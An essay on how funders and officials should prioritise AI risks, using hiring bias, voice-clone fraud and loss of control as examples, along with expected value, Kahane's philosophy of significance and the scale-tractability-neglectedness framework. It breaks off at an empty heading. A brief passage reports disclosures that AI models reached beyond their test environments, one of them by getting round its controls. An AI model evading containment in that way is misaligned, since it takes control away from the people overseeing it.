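# What makes an AI risk significant enough to prioritise, and not only worth addressing

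## What do "valuable", "significant" and "a priority" mean when said of a risk?

The harms that artificial intelligence (AI) already causes or could cause range from unfair job rejections to, on some accounts, human extinction. Governments, companies, charities and researchers all work on reducing these risks, but none has the money or staff to work on every risk at once, so they have to put some first. Arguments about which to put first often go wrong early because people use "valuable", "significant" and "a priority" as though they meant the same thing.

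Addressing a risk is valuable if reducing it would do some good, regardless of what else one could do instead. A risk is significant, or important, if it matters enough compared with what else is at stake to merit attention and concern. It is a priority if the next dollar or hour of work should go to it before the alternatives.

### A hiring tool, a fraud and a catastrophe

Suppose a mid-sized firm buys software to sort job applications. The software was trained on the firm's past hiring, and it gives lower scores to women who took a few years out of work, so some good candidates never get an interview. The harm falls on particular people, an auditor could find it by comparing rejection rates, and the firm could switch the software off at any time.

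AI-enabled fraud is bigger and harder to stop. Criminals clone a voice from a recording and telephone someone who trusts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes executives who authorised transfers of millions and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In one study it cites, listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody has good figures for the total damage, partly because victims are too embarrassed to report it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counts AI incidents and hazards of all kinds, and its count rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. But the count is based on media reports, so it can change with press coverage as well as with crime.

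The catastrophe is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require a system with abilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity, for instance through access to large computing facilities. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others find loss of control itself implausible, because they doubt that AI systems will ever have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

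In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had since reached beyond test environments and affected real systems. A model got round the controls in OpenAI's case, and staff had misconfigured the tests in Anthropic's. People could still stop the models, so neither case comes near the definition above, but both make it harder to treat the subject as pure speculation.

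### Three judgements about the same risks

A programme officer at a charitable foundation might think that fraud, loss of control and the hiring software at one firm are all risks worth reducing. She calls only fraud and loss of control significant, because the hiring software does not seem to her to merit the foundation's concern compared with the other two. She has one grant of a million dollars to make, and she gives all of it to a fraud project. She chooses fraud because a group of banks has a working method for checking suspicious calls and lacks only the money to spread it, while the researchers she would fund on loss of control already have more money than they can find people to spend it on.

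Her judgements are consistent. A colleague could agree with her about the value and significance of all three and still fund the work on loss of control, because he knows of a laboratory that could start next month.

Almost any harm passes the test of value, which is why passing it settles so little. Significance is harder to come by, since, as Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, puts it, a thing needs some value to be significant but can have value without being important enough to merit attention. It also depends on the domain, the range of things within which someone is judging. For the firm's head of personnel the hiring software may well be the most significant AI risk there is. Nothing about the harm has changed between her office and the foundation's; the comparison has. (If thousands of employers bought the same software, the harm itself would grow, and the foundation might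 have to think again.)

Whether a risk is a priority also depends on who is asking, what they can do, what others are already doing, and what happens if they wait.

Hospital emergency rooms make these three judgements separately. Stitching a man's cut finger is valuable, but the injury is minor compared with the other patients' conditions. A woman's broken hip is significant, but once a nurse has checked her over and given her painkillers, she can wait an hour for the surgeon with little harm. A teenager with a severe allergic reaction is the priority for the next free member of staff because he needs adrenaline within minutes. A patient in cardiac arrest is in more danger than anyone else, but if six people are already treating him, a seventh doctor would mostly get in the way and should help someone else.

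The comparison with AI is limited because emergency staff have treated many allergic reactions and know what the injection does, while nobody has that kind of experience with loss of control. A funder therefore has to guess both how large the danger is and how much the work it funds would reduce it.

People regularly hear "this is not our priority" as "this does not matter". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the others to different assessments, including a United Nations scientific panel. A campaigner against biased hiring software could easily conclude that they now think bias matters less. Their stated reason is that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and they warn that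 including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for policy action. They were setting priorities for their own effort, and one can accept their choice without believing anything about how much bias matters.

### Expected value and the next dollar

Comparing a harm that is already happening with one that may never happen takes some way of allowing for the odds. The usual tool is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. With invented figures, a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and a 99% chance that nobody dies, comes to

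0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000 deaths.

The figure of 10,000 expected deaths measures how much the gamble counts. It isn't a prediction of the death toll, since either a million people die or none do. This method treats the gamble as being as bad as a certain loss of 10,000 lives.

The result is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. If the probability is one in ten thousand instead of 1%, the result falls to 100 deaths; if it is one in ten, the result rises to 100,000. This is a modest problem for fraud, because everyone agrees that fraud happens and the doubt is over how much. But for loss of control, some experts find the scenario implausible and others find extinction plausible, so their results differ by the same factor as their probabilities.

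Even a reliable expected value would not tell the programme officer where to send her million. It measures the total at stake, and she needs the marginal value, the good that the next unit of resources would do. Suppose one problem threatens 10,000 deaths in expectation and another threatens 500. Her million would reduce the larger problem by a hundredth of one per cent and the smaller by one per cent:

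10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 death averted, against 500 × 0.01 = 5 deaths averted.

The smaller problem gets the grant, although the larger has twenty times as much at stake. This is the seventh doctor again, with numbers.

Total stakes still matter. No amount of money spent on the smaller problem can avert more than 500 deaths, and the same proportional progress averts more deaths when the problem is larger. If the same million could reduce the larger problem by 0.1 per cent, it would avert ten deaths there and the ranking would reverse. The ranking can also reverse over time, even if the total at stake in the other problem stays the same, because the first million for fraud prevention may fund the easy improvements and the tenth may achieve very little. People who compare problems professionally usually estimate the marginal figure from a problem's scale, its tractability (how much of it a given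 proportional increase in resources would solve) and its neglectedness (how few resources it already receives).

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* is an essay by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that ranks global problems for people choosing careers. It uses similar wording, referring to extinction "or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity". Under both definitions, the loss must be permanent. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could recover.

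Loss of control and existential risk overlap, but a scenario can involve one without the other. Bengio and colleagues count a scenario as loss of control if regaining control would be extremely costly, even if people eventually managed it, and a disaster from which they did recover control need not be existential. An existential catastrophe could also happen with certain people still in control. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a dangerous group that uses AI to gain and keep unprecedented power over everyone else.

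Official vocabulary is looser. The World Internet Conference has a single category of "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", for major consequences that are widespread and difficult to reverse. Such consequences need not be permanent, so "catastrophic AI risk" may include many disasters from which humanity would recover, and an argument that rests on permanence does not automatically apply to them.

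### Cause prioritisation, and why AI sharpened it

Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming, pandemics and AI, to decide which should get the next resources. Ordinary charity evaluation, by contrast, helps a donor who has already chosen malaria find the best malaria charity. Most of the people who do cause prioritisation under that name belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means. They include philosophers, economists and grantmakers. The comparisons are awkward because each field uses its own units. A health economist counts years of healthy life, an animal charity may count hens out of cages, and someone who works on extinction measures a career's work as a small change in the probability of extinction.

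80,000 Hours puts the challenges of advanced AI at the top of its list because of their scale, their urgency and the "promising but neglected opportunities to address them". It estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important of these challenges, far fewer than work on climate change. The small number supports calling these challenges a priority in the strict sense, because a newcomer usually adds more to a small field than to a crowded one. But a field can also be small because nobody knows what to do in it, so 80,000 Hours must also argue, as it does, that the work is tractable.

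Disputes of this sort are older than AI, but people worried about malaria and people worried about asteroids seldom wanted the same grant. With AI, those worried about biased software and those worried about extinction often compete for the time of the same regulators and companies. The harms they point to also differ in evidence and severity, which matter most for a comparison. The World Internet Conference finds many incidents and substantial actual harm from misuse and crime. For catastrophic risks, it finds limited real-world exposure, evidence that comes mainly from tests and expert opinion, and potentially severe consequences. Readers can agree on all these facts and still rank the risks differently, with those who care most about evidence putting fraud first and those who care most about severity putting loss of control first.

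Waiting for better evidence makes much more sense for fraud than for an outcome that nobody can reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and policymakers who wait may leave society exposed. With fraud, people are harmed during the wait, but banks and police learn something from each case that helps them with the next. With an irreversible outcome there is no next case, which is a reason to act before there is proof. But someone could give the same reason for almost any imagined disaster, so it is not enough on its own to choose between them.

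The World Internet Conference also starts from the scarcity of governance resources and public attention, and sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgent harms with local effects, such as most fraud, call for a rapid response. For dangers that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, the main work should come before deployment, in tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to shut a system down. Slow, widespread harms need long-term monitoring. Local harms that are easy to correct can be left to routine management, which would presumably cover one firm's hiring software, at least until many more employers used it. The scheme sensibly matches each risk with a kind of response, but it sets no numerical thresholds and leaves out what each response would cost or achieve. An official who could hire either a fraud investigator or a specialist in dangerous-capability tests,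 but not both, would still not know which to choose.

That official and the programme officer can both accept that all three risks are worth reducing. They still need to know what else must be true of a risk for it to merit serious concern beside the others, and whether meriting that concern means it should get the next hire or the next million dollars. Some of their advisers are strong longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter most and might tell them that the hiring software matters very little.

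## When does something that has value also have significance?

A strong longtermist who says that the hiring software matters very little can still accept that it harmed the women it marked down. He may mean only that their loss is small compared with everything else at stake. Guy Kahane, an Oxford philosopher, has written several papers on this difference between value and significance. They are about whether human beings matter in so large a universe, so using his view to sort AI risks extends it beyond its original subject.

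### Why having value is not enough

Kahane thinks the size of the universe doesn't affect intrinsic value, the value something has in itself and not as a means to something else. Pain is bad because of how it feels, and it feels the same in a small universe as in an infinite one. People who look at the night sky and feel that nothing they do matters seem to be judging the worth of their lives by the size of the universe, which is a mistake if "worth" means intrinsic value. But he doesn't conclude that they are confused, because they may accept that their lives have value and still fear that their lives are unimportant.

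He points out that people who call something insignificant rarely mean that it has no value. Some value is necessary for significance, but not sufficient.

Kahane accepts that the gap between value and significance exists partly because people have limited time and feeling. Nobody could attend to every pain in the world, so most go unnoticed. But he thinks some responses would be wrong even without those limits. For example, someone who frets about a stain on his suit just after seeing people die in a terrible accident is responding badly to his situation. The stain is as bad as it would have been on a quiet day, but the deaths make it insignificant.

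An event can also become less significant as the view broadens. Kahane imagines a tragic incident that fills many pages of the local newspaper in Didcot, an English town. It gets a footnote in a history of the county and no mention in the annals of England. The people involved suffered just as much whichever history we read, and the historian of England can leave the incident out without being mistaken about how much they suffered.

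Kahane's test is the attention something deserves, which may be far from the attention it gets, because people often obsess over trivial things.

### The Value Impact view

In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Kahane turns these remarks into a definition, which he calls the Value Impact view. Something's importance in a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the domain's overall intrinsic value, compared with other things in that domain. The greater the difference, the more attention and concern it merits. Overall value is the balance of good and bad, so something can be important because it does great harm. In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, he gives the example of a careless laboratory technician who sets off a deadly global epidemic. If the epidemic ended humanity, the technician would arguably be one of the most important people who ever lived.

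Suppose a salesman lets slip a revealing remark that offends a client. The slip may be important relative to the sale, his career and his family's prospects, but it is trivial relative to his country, even if it makes the country slightly worse. In itself the slip is less bad than a headache, because a headache hurts, but it can matter far more because of its effects. Much of AI safety deals with things that matter because of their effects. A wrong setting on a test computer hurts nobody in itself, but it could matter a great deal if it let a dangerous model reach the internet.

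Something's importance also depends on how important other things are. The playwright Ben Jonson was important in Elizabethan England, but Kahane points out that he would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had been the same. "Important" is like "small" in this way, since we can't tell whether an object is small for its room without knowing the size of the other things in the room. People also talk about importance comparatively in everyday life, as in an example from a University of Colorado Boulder piece (2023), where someone who says that possessions matter less than you think implies that other things matter more.

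Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, puts the comparison as a fraction:

significance of an event = value of the event ÷ value of everything in the universe.

He first tries dividing a thing's value by the size of the universe and rejects the result. If a universe the size of a football field contained only a child being tortured, shrinking it to the size of a bedroom would make the torture more significant, which is absurd. Dividing by the total value in the universe gives 1 at either size, because the torture is the only thing of moral concern there. If ten thousand children were suffering in the same way, the figure for each child would fall to 1/10,000, although no child's pain would be any less bad.

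The fraction works here because everything in the example is bad. If the goods and evils in a domain nearly cancelled out, the total would be close to zero, and dividing the badness of a stubbed toe by it could make the toe seem enormously significant. To avoid this, one would have to add up the sizes of the goods and evils and ignore their signs. Kahane says only that importance is "a function of" the difference something makes, though in simple cases he is willing to treat it as a fixed amount divided among contributors. Lovett and Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, explore a closely related view called Proportionalism. They define importance as how much it is fitting to care about something (more about the refugee crisis than about Formula One, for instance), and under Proportionalism this depends on the thing's share of the world's total value.

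Most harms have several causes, and Kahane leaves open how to divide the importance among them. He also lets us measure the difference a thing makes either by the value it actually brings about or by the value that would have been gained or lost without it. His own argument works with either measure, but the choice matters for AI fraud. Suppose criminals with cloned voices stole $100 million last year, and would have stolen $80 million with forged emails if voice cloning had not existed. Voice cloning contributed to the whole $100 million but increased the total by $20 million. A foundation that wants to know how much of the problem is due to AI needs the smaller figure, which is much harder to get because nobody keeps records of the frauds that criminals would have committed instead.

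Importance comes in degrees, but people also call things important outright, meaning important enough. Kahane warns that "insignificant" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean either not important at all or not important enough to count as important. The programme officer who left the hiring software off her list of significant risks could defensibly have meant only that it wasn't important enough. Kahane gives no rule for where "enough" begins, so two people could agree on the size of every harm in a domain and still disagree about which ones to call significant.

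Under the final part of the definition, something important calls for attention in proportion to its importance. A disfiguring skin condition may be an important fact in someone's life, but Kahane says its importance would shrink at once during a catastrophic plague. The attention is due only from people concerned with the domain. Kahane thinks he can justifiably know nothing about events of immense importance in Moldovan history. Similarly, loss of control could be one of the most important subjects in the world without every personnel manager having to study it.

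### Causal reach, lasting marks and fixed thresholds

In *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, the philosopher Nick Hughes (2017) suggests that the feeling of insignificance under the night sky is about how little power we have. He describes a mass of warm, moist air that turns a tropical storm into a hurricane, which then strikes only uninhabited land. Meteorologists would call the air significant, though it makes nobody better or worse off. So some significance is purely causal, and Hughes argues that we lack this kind on the cosmic scale. He observes that writers who describe the feeling dwell on how small and brief we are. They never mention whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, which Kahane thinks would settle our cosmic significance. Hughes suspects the feeling would go away if we could steer distant stars to suit our purposes.

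Kahane replies that steering stars to suit our purposes would presumably achieve something worthwhile, such as settling new planets, so the example mixes power with value. He separates them by imagining an "orbit turner", a device that changes the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies and, by assumption, makes nothing better or worse. People might enjoy using it for a while, but they would have no reason to push a planet one way or the other, and everything they cared about on Earth would matter just as much as before.

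Hughes grants that power is valuable only as a means, and in the Irish Times interview *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?*, he allows that humanity may be significant in value even though it is not in causal terms. The two philosophers now disagree mostly about what people are feeling. Hughes may well be right about that, but someone choosing between risks needs to identify the kind of significance that merits concern, and causal reach alone isn't enough for that. A software update that renamed one hidden file on every computer in the world would have huge causal reach, but if it harmed nobody, there would be no reason to worry about it.

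According to a more plausible rival view, something is significant only if it has a large causal effect and makes a large difference to value. Kahane calls this the Combined View and attributes it to Robert Nozick and, more tentatively, to David Benatar, who links significance to leaving a mark. It fits obvious examples such as Hitler and the Buddha. Kahane accepts that wide effects usually make something more significant, because they usually reach more of what has value, but he denies that their breadth matters in itself. For example, the mayor of New York is more important than the governor of Alaska, who governs far more territory but far fewer people.

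His best counterexample to the Combined View is a fairly pleasant life that ends in a short period of terrible suffering. The suffering has no effect on the earlier years, yet it makes the whole life much worse, and nobody could properly tell the story of that life without it. He also argues that Kafka would have been an important writer even if his friend Max Brod had burned the manuscripts, as Kafka asked. This is less convincing, because someone could say that the burned novels had great value but no importance, as Nozick says of chess.

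The case of suffering at the end of a life is relevant to the fraud example. If an elderly man loses his savings to a scammer using a cloned voice and is too embarrassed to tell anyone, his loss may have no further effects, such as a bank changing its checks or a newspaper running the story. His misery still counts in full towards how badly things are going in his country. Someone who judged harms by their further effects would underrate it.

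Benatar separately objects that a thing can have more value than anything else without having much value. The bowhead whale may live for two centuries, but even if no creature anywhere lived longer, that would still be a short time by the standards of the universe. This suggests a fixed threshold of value that something must have or affect to be important. Kahane replies that nobody has said where the threshold lies, and that if humanity fell short of it, we would also be unimportant on Earth, but Benatar denies that we are. He adds that "immense" and "negligible" are comparative terms. Earthly life is immensely valuable next to a lone slug, but its value would be close to negligible among thousands of great civilisations.

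A fixed threshold for significance is more attractive for harms than for humanity's place in the universe. A thousand deaths seem significant however many other people are dying, and a trivial problem seems trivial even when there is nothing worse. Suppose a firm's only AI risk is that its chatbot will misspell customers' names. If significance depends on comparison with the firm's other AI risks, the misspelling is as significant as any risk could be, because there are no others. Kahane's view can avoid this result if the domain is the whole firm, so that the misspelling is compared with problems such as unpaid wages and a blocked fire exit. But then a list of "the most significant AI risks" shows only how those risks compare with one another, and the top one might not be significant compared with problems unrelated to AI.

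People also call things important when no value is at stake. *On the Idea of Importance* (1946) calls this "relational importance", meaning that a thing matters in relation to some interest. The paper contrasts this with what "really matters", and describes importance as a "bridge notion" that covers both. It also cites the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who preferred to call good theorems "serious" because "important" was ambiguous. Kahane draws a similar distinction. A cogwheel is important for a clock to work, and something might be important for counting blades of grass, but this gives nobody a reason to care unless they already want the clock to run or the grass counted.

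People can easily confuse relational importance with importance relative to a domain. When the head of personnel says that the hiring software is important to the firm, she may mean that a lawsuit over it would cut profits, or that it does one of the worse things that happen to the people who work or apply there. Only the second claim concerns significance in Kahane's sense. If the firm settled its lawsuits cheaply and kept the software, the problem would matter less to its profits but would be just as bad for the applicants.

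### A firm, a country and all of time

Kahane's examples are mostly things that exist or have happened, whereas a risk may never materialise. If AI systems never escape human control, the risk of losing control will have made no difference to value, apart from the worry and spending it caused. One could say its significance is unknown for now, much as Kahane says we cannot yet tell whether humanity is cosmically significant. A funder who has to choose this year can't wait to find out, but she can compare expected values within a domain.

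At the firm, suppose that 2,000 people work there or apply for jobs, and that the software costs 50 of them an interview they deserved. It is tempting to think that loss of control drops out of so small a domain. It doesn't, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill these 2,000 people too. Someone who puts the chance of that at one in a thousand over the same period must count

2,000 × 0.001 = 2 expected deaths,

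which most people would think worse than 50 lost interviews. Someone who puts it at one in a million must count 0.002 deaths, and could reasonably say that the hiring software is the most significant AI risk at the firm. So the head of personnel cannot rank the software first just by pointing out that her responsibilities end at the firm's door. She also has to think that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

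In a country of 60 million, the same 50 lost interviews are among millions of job applications, so the bias in one firm's software becomes almost insignificant. The expected deaths from loss of control rise in proportion to the population, to 60,000 on the higher estimate and 60 on the lower, so their share of what is at stake stays the same. Fraud also keeps roughly the same share if criminals phone people across the country at about the same rate as they phone the firm's employees. Broadening the view makes a harm less significant only when the harm is local, as with the incident in Didcot and the bias in one firm's software.

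Most frauds are also local when measured against all of time. They happen within a few decades of what could be a very long history, so their share of it becomes tiny even if they ruin millions of people. If people recovered from a loss of control, its share would also shrink, though more slowly if recovery took centuries. A permanent loss of control would affect every later generation, so its share would not shrink. This is why strong longtermists care so much about whether a catastrophe would be permanent.

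The Value Impact view leaves open which of these domains to use, so a personnel manager, a minister and a longtermist could give different answers to "is biased hiring software significant?" and all be right. Kahane treats the widest domain as special because it alone leaves nothing out, and he calls seeing things from there the ultimate way of seeing them in proportion. But he recommends taking that perspective only some of the time, so anyone who wants a ministry to set its budget by the widest domain needs a further argument.

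### Does significance give a reason to act?

A problem's significance can differ greatly from the strength of our reasons to act on it, as a case that Kahane does not discuss shows. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 children a year in one country, and a vaccine that costs $10 million would end it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a million equally bad deaths happen in the known universe each year, so the disease accounts for one in a thousand of them. Astronomers then discover a civilisation where a billion beings a year die just as badly, in a galaxy too far away for anyone on Earth ever to help them.

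The disease now accounts for about one in a million of all such deaths:

1,000 ÷ 1,001,000,000 ≈ 0.000001.

In the widest domain, the disease is now a thousandth as significant as it was. But the health minister has as much reason to buy the vaccine as she had the day before, because the same money would save the same children. Cancelling the order because of the astronomers' discovery would be a terrible mistake. If the discovery then turned out to be a fault in the telescope, the disease would regain all its lost significance, but the vaccine would be no better a purchase than before. Even the man with the stained suit has as much reason as ever to take it to the cleaner's on Monday, if he can do nothing for the victims of the accident.

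A defender of the Value Impact view could answer that the minister has picked the wrong domain. If she considers only harms she can affect, the distant deaths drop out and the disease is as significant as before. This answer works for the original case but not for a slight variation. If she could save exactly one being in the distant galaxy for $10 million, the distant deaths would become a harm she can affect. All billion of them would return to the domain, making the disease less significant again, even though the vaccine would do a thousand times as much good each year for the same price. To get the right answer, she would have to ignore the total size of each harm and go by marginal value, which, unlike significance, depends on costs and on what works.

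The better reply is that significance concerns what merits attention and concern, not what to do. Attention and concern can be fitting even where action is impossible. People mourn the victims of past massacres and think it would be wrong to forget them. Someone could likewise grieve for a billion distant beings and then go back to ordering vaccines, without being wrong to do either. Kahane makes this reply slightly harder to defend by writing that important things merit "sufficient weight" as well as attention. If he means weight in decisions, the vaccine case counts against him. But in a footnote about whether all people matter equally, he accepts that importance can also mean the difference something should make when people deliberate, and that his account does not cover this sense. Bernard Williams, a philosopher whose dismissal of cosmic significance Kahane rejects, called something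 close to this "deliberative priority". A traveller may think it very important that the weather stays fine, but give it no weight in her decisions because she cannot change it.

This reply saves the view by narrowing what it implies. To conclude that we should fund work on a risk because it is much larger than the others, we also need a premise about what the money would achieve.

Significance still has some practical use, mainly before anyone knows what can be done. After the astronomers' announcement, it would be reasonable to check very carefully whether the distant civilisation really was out of reach, and much less reasonable to go to such trouble over a single distant headache. Loss of control is a similar but more ordinary case, since even people who think it could happen are often unsure how to prevent it. The more is at stake, the more effort it is worth making to find out what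 can be done, provided the inquiry has some chance of turning up something useful. So the programme officer who thinks loss of control is significant has a good reason to ask researchers every year what they could do with another million dollars. If they keep telling her they cannot find anyone to hire, she should keep funding the banks.

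## How is importance measured when causes compete for money and people?

The programme officer wants her million dollars to go where it will do the most good, but she can't look up how much good the next million would do in each field. She could come close for malaria, because charities know roughly what their past programmes cost and how many deaths they prevented. Nobody has a similar record for work on loss of control. Effective altruists therefore break the figure into scale, tractability and neglectedness, which they hope are easier to estimate separately.

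### From a checklist to a formula

*How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a chapter of the philosopher Michael Plant's doctoral thesis, traces the method to a 2014 post by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, about which areas of American policy to fund. The framework began as a checklist, on which a problem did better if it was larger, easier to solve or less crowded. It had no rule for weighing these against each other, so it couldn't settle a choice between a problem that was twice as large and one that received half as much money. Plant credits the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt with finding a way, in 2016, to define the factors so that they could be multiplied together. 80,000 Hours made a similar change, which it explained in a 2017 post, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. It stopped giving tractability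 a qualitative score and began asking what percentage of a problem people would solve by doubling the resources spent on it.

Plant quotes the definitions of William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's leaders, who treats each factor as a ratio:

scale = good done ÷ percentage points of the problem solved

tractability = percentage points solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars spent

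Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar spent, which is the marginal value the programme officer wants. The other units cancel, just as price per kilo times kilos per box gives price per box. Neglectedness is high when a field's budget is small, because an extra $1 million is a 2% increase for a field with $50 million but only a 0.1% increase for one with $1 billion.

Here are two invented problems, with good measured in arbitrary units:

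| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per percentage point solved | 10,000 units | 100 units |
| Cost of 1% more resources | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Percentage points solved by that 1% | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Good done by $1 million | 10 units | 100 units |

For A, an extra $10 million solves 0.01 points, which is worth 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 units, or 10 units per million dollars. For B, half a million dollars solves 0.5 points, which is worth 100 × 0.5 = 50 units, or 100 units per million dollars. A has 100 times the scale of B, but B is 50 times as tractable and 20 times as neglected, a combined factor of 1,000, so B yields ten times as many units per dollar.

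The result depends heavily on how much other people are already doing. Suppose A's budget were $10 million instead of $1 billion, and a 1% increase still solved 0.01 points. That increase would cost $100,000, so a million dollars would buy about 1,000 units and A would come out ahead by ten to one. A huge problem on which progress is slow can still come first if hardly anyone is working on it. 80,000 Hours makes roughly this argument about AI.

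### Scores and exchange rates

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses logarithmic scores because problems differ so much. Two extra points on any factor mean ten times as much of it, so one can add the scores instead of multiplying the ratios. A problem scores 4 for tractability if doubling the effort would solve 1% of it, and 6 if doubling would solve 10%. A field that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that receives $10 million scores 8.

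Scale is the hardest factor to score across causes, because it requires exchange rates between different kinds of good. 80,000 Hours gives the same score to reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1% as to saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, roughly what it expects from a cure for cancer. A reader who thought the reduction in extinction risk was worth a tenth as much would subtract two points from the score of every problem measured that way and leave malaria's score unchanged. 80,000 Hours calls these exchange rates extremely uncertain. It counts effects on future generations towards scale, but people who don't share its values can use their own measure of good in the same formula.

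80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the total scores differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, its 2016 scores made AI risk more than a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, well above that threshold. But 80,000 Hours doubts that the largest gaps its method produces are real, since a very high score may just be the result of a mistake.

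### Why not estimate cost-effectiveness directly?

Suppose someone asks the programme officer how much of the loss-of-control problem the world would solve by doubling its spending. To answer, she has to think about what the money would buy, perhaps better tests for dangerous capabilities or more researchers studying how to monitor AI systems. Plant doubts the number could come from anywhere else. Since she wants to do as much good as possible, she should consider the best uses of the money she knows about, not the average ones. He therefore argues that people who rank causes are ranking the best solutions they have in mind. On this view, "fraud is a higher priority than loss of control" means "the best fraud project I know of does more good per dollar than the best loss-of-control project I know of".

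If he is right, scale can seem unnecessary. In the example above, anyone who knows that a million dollars buys 10 units from A and 100 from B can choose between them without the other rows of the table. 80,000 Hours' more popular guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, also makes the distinction between causes and projects seem small, since it recommends the same steps for choosing between pandemics and global health as for choosing between research on malaria and research on HIV.

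Plant still thinks the three factors are useful for discarding problems quickly. A funder can turn down a perpetual motion machine without studying the blueprints, because no design will work. She doesn't need to rescue a child from a pond if someone else is already doing it. She can also dismiss a problem so small that no solution to it could compete with what she already funds. He compares this to planning a holiday, where people rule out whole countries as too expensive before comparing towns. For the remaining problems, he recommends making a rough estimate of the best solution to each, and then a careful one.

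80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible where good data exist. It defends the framework because such data are often missing, especially for political advocacy and original research, which make up much of the work on loss of control. Breaking a guess into parts at least lets two people see where they disagree. For example, one may think loss of control is unlikely, while the other thinks it likely but can't name anything worth funding.

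This is a good reply, but it doesn't remove Plant's main worry. A funder who hasn't heard of a good solution will give the cause a low score, drop it and then have little reason to look again. The programme officer and her colleague rank loss of control differently only because he has heard of one laboratory that she hasn't.

### Do the factors overlap?

The researcher John Halstead has argued that neglectedness is only one of the things that determine tractability, because the early money in a field tends to fund the easiest improvements. Plant replies that a funder facing diminishing returns needs to know both how quickly progress slows as money comes in and how much has already come in. If every dollar achieved the same amount, the funder could ignore neglectedness.

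The two factors separate neatly in one special case, which 80,000 Hours thinks is also the most likely one. Suppose the percentage of a problem solved, P, rises with the logarithm of the resources spent, R:

P = k ln R + a constant, so that dP/dR = k/R.

Every doubling of resources then solves another k ln 2, or about 0.69k, percentage points of the problem, whatever the starting budget. Tractability therefore stays fixed, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the budget. One can estimate tractability without knowing the budget, then divide by the budget.

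No problem can follow this curve for ever, because enough doublings would solve more than 100% of it. A field may also run out of good projects suddenly, as the programme officer's fraud work could once every bank had adopted the new checks. Funders therefore have to estimate tractability again at each level of spending. A crowded field can still be the best one to fund, because the framework favours the less crowded of two problems only if they are otherwise alike.

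Adding up the scores can rightly rank a seemingly trivial and hopeless problem above a larger, more tractable one, because a score of 0 on 80,000 Hours' scales stands for a small amount rather than nothing. For example, a problem that scores 0 for scale, 0 for tractability and 12 for neglectedness beats one that scores 4, 4 and 2, by 12 points to 10. The first problem causes the loss of 100 years of healthy life a year, and doubling its $100,000 budget would solve 0.01% of it, which works out at $10 million per healthy year saved. The second causes the loss of 10,000 healthy years a year, and doubling its $10 billion budget would solve 1% of it, or $100 million per healthy year saved. Both are terrible uses of money, but the first saves ten times as much healthy life per dollar, as the scores imply.

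### What does "neglected" mean?

The framework scores a problem's neglectedness only by the resources it receives. In ordinary English, "neglected" means wrongly ignored, but a funder using that meaning would have to know that a problem deserved more money before she could score it. The Thing of Things essay *Effective Altruism* adds to the confusion by using "neglectedness" for the good an additional person would do, which is what the whole formula is meant to calculate.

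A field can be small for good or bad reasons. Few institutes try to prevent ageing directly, partly because many scientists think it is very hard. 80,000 Hours accepts that a small field is a promising sign only if others stay away for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people who would benefit.

The count also depends on whether the resource is money or people. *Effective Altruism* points out that young causes often need people who can start organisations and gain surprisingly little from more money. Loss of control could therefore be an excellent field for a graduate choosing a career but a poor one for the programme officer's grant.

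Some effort is not counted because people make it for reasons other than solving the problem. Banks look for fraud to protect their own money, and AI companies want models that follow instructions because customers will pay for them. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the work of people who have set out to solve the problem. It allows for other work by lowering the problem's tractability score, reasoning that others will have already tried many of the promising ideas. This is reasonable as long as the scorer makes that adjustment.

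A deeper disagreement is about whether small fields are better. *Effective Altruism* quotes the socialist writer Nathan J. Robinson, who complains that effective altruists think too little about mass movements. If a law on AI will pass only when enough voters demand it, the ten-thousandth campaigner may achieve more than the tenth. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase, mostly within organisations, but thinks they normally diminish across a whole problem. Diminishing returns seem a safer assumption for research grants than for politics, where a campaign that falls just short may achieve very little.

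### How the list is cut

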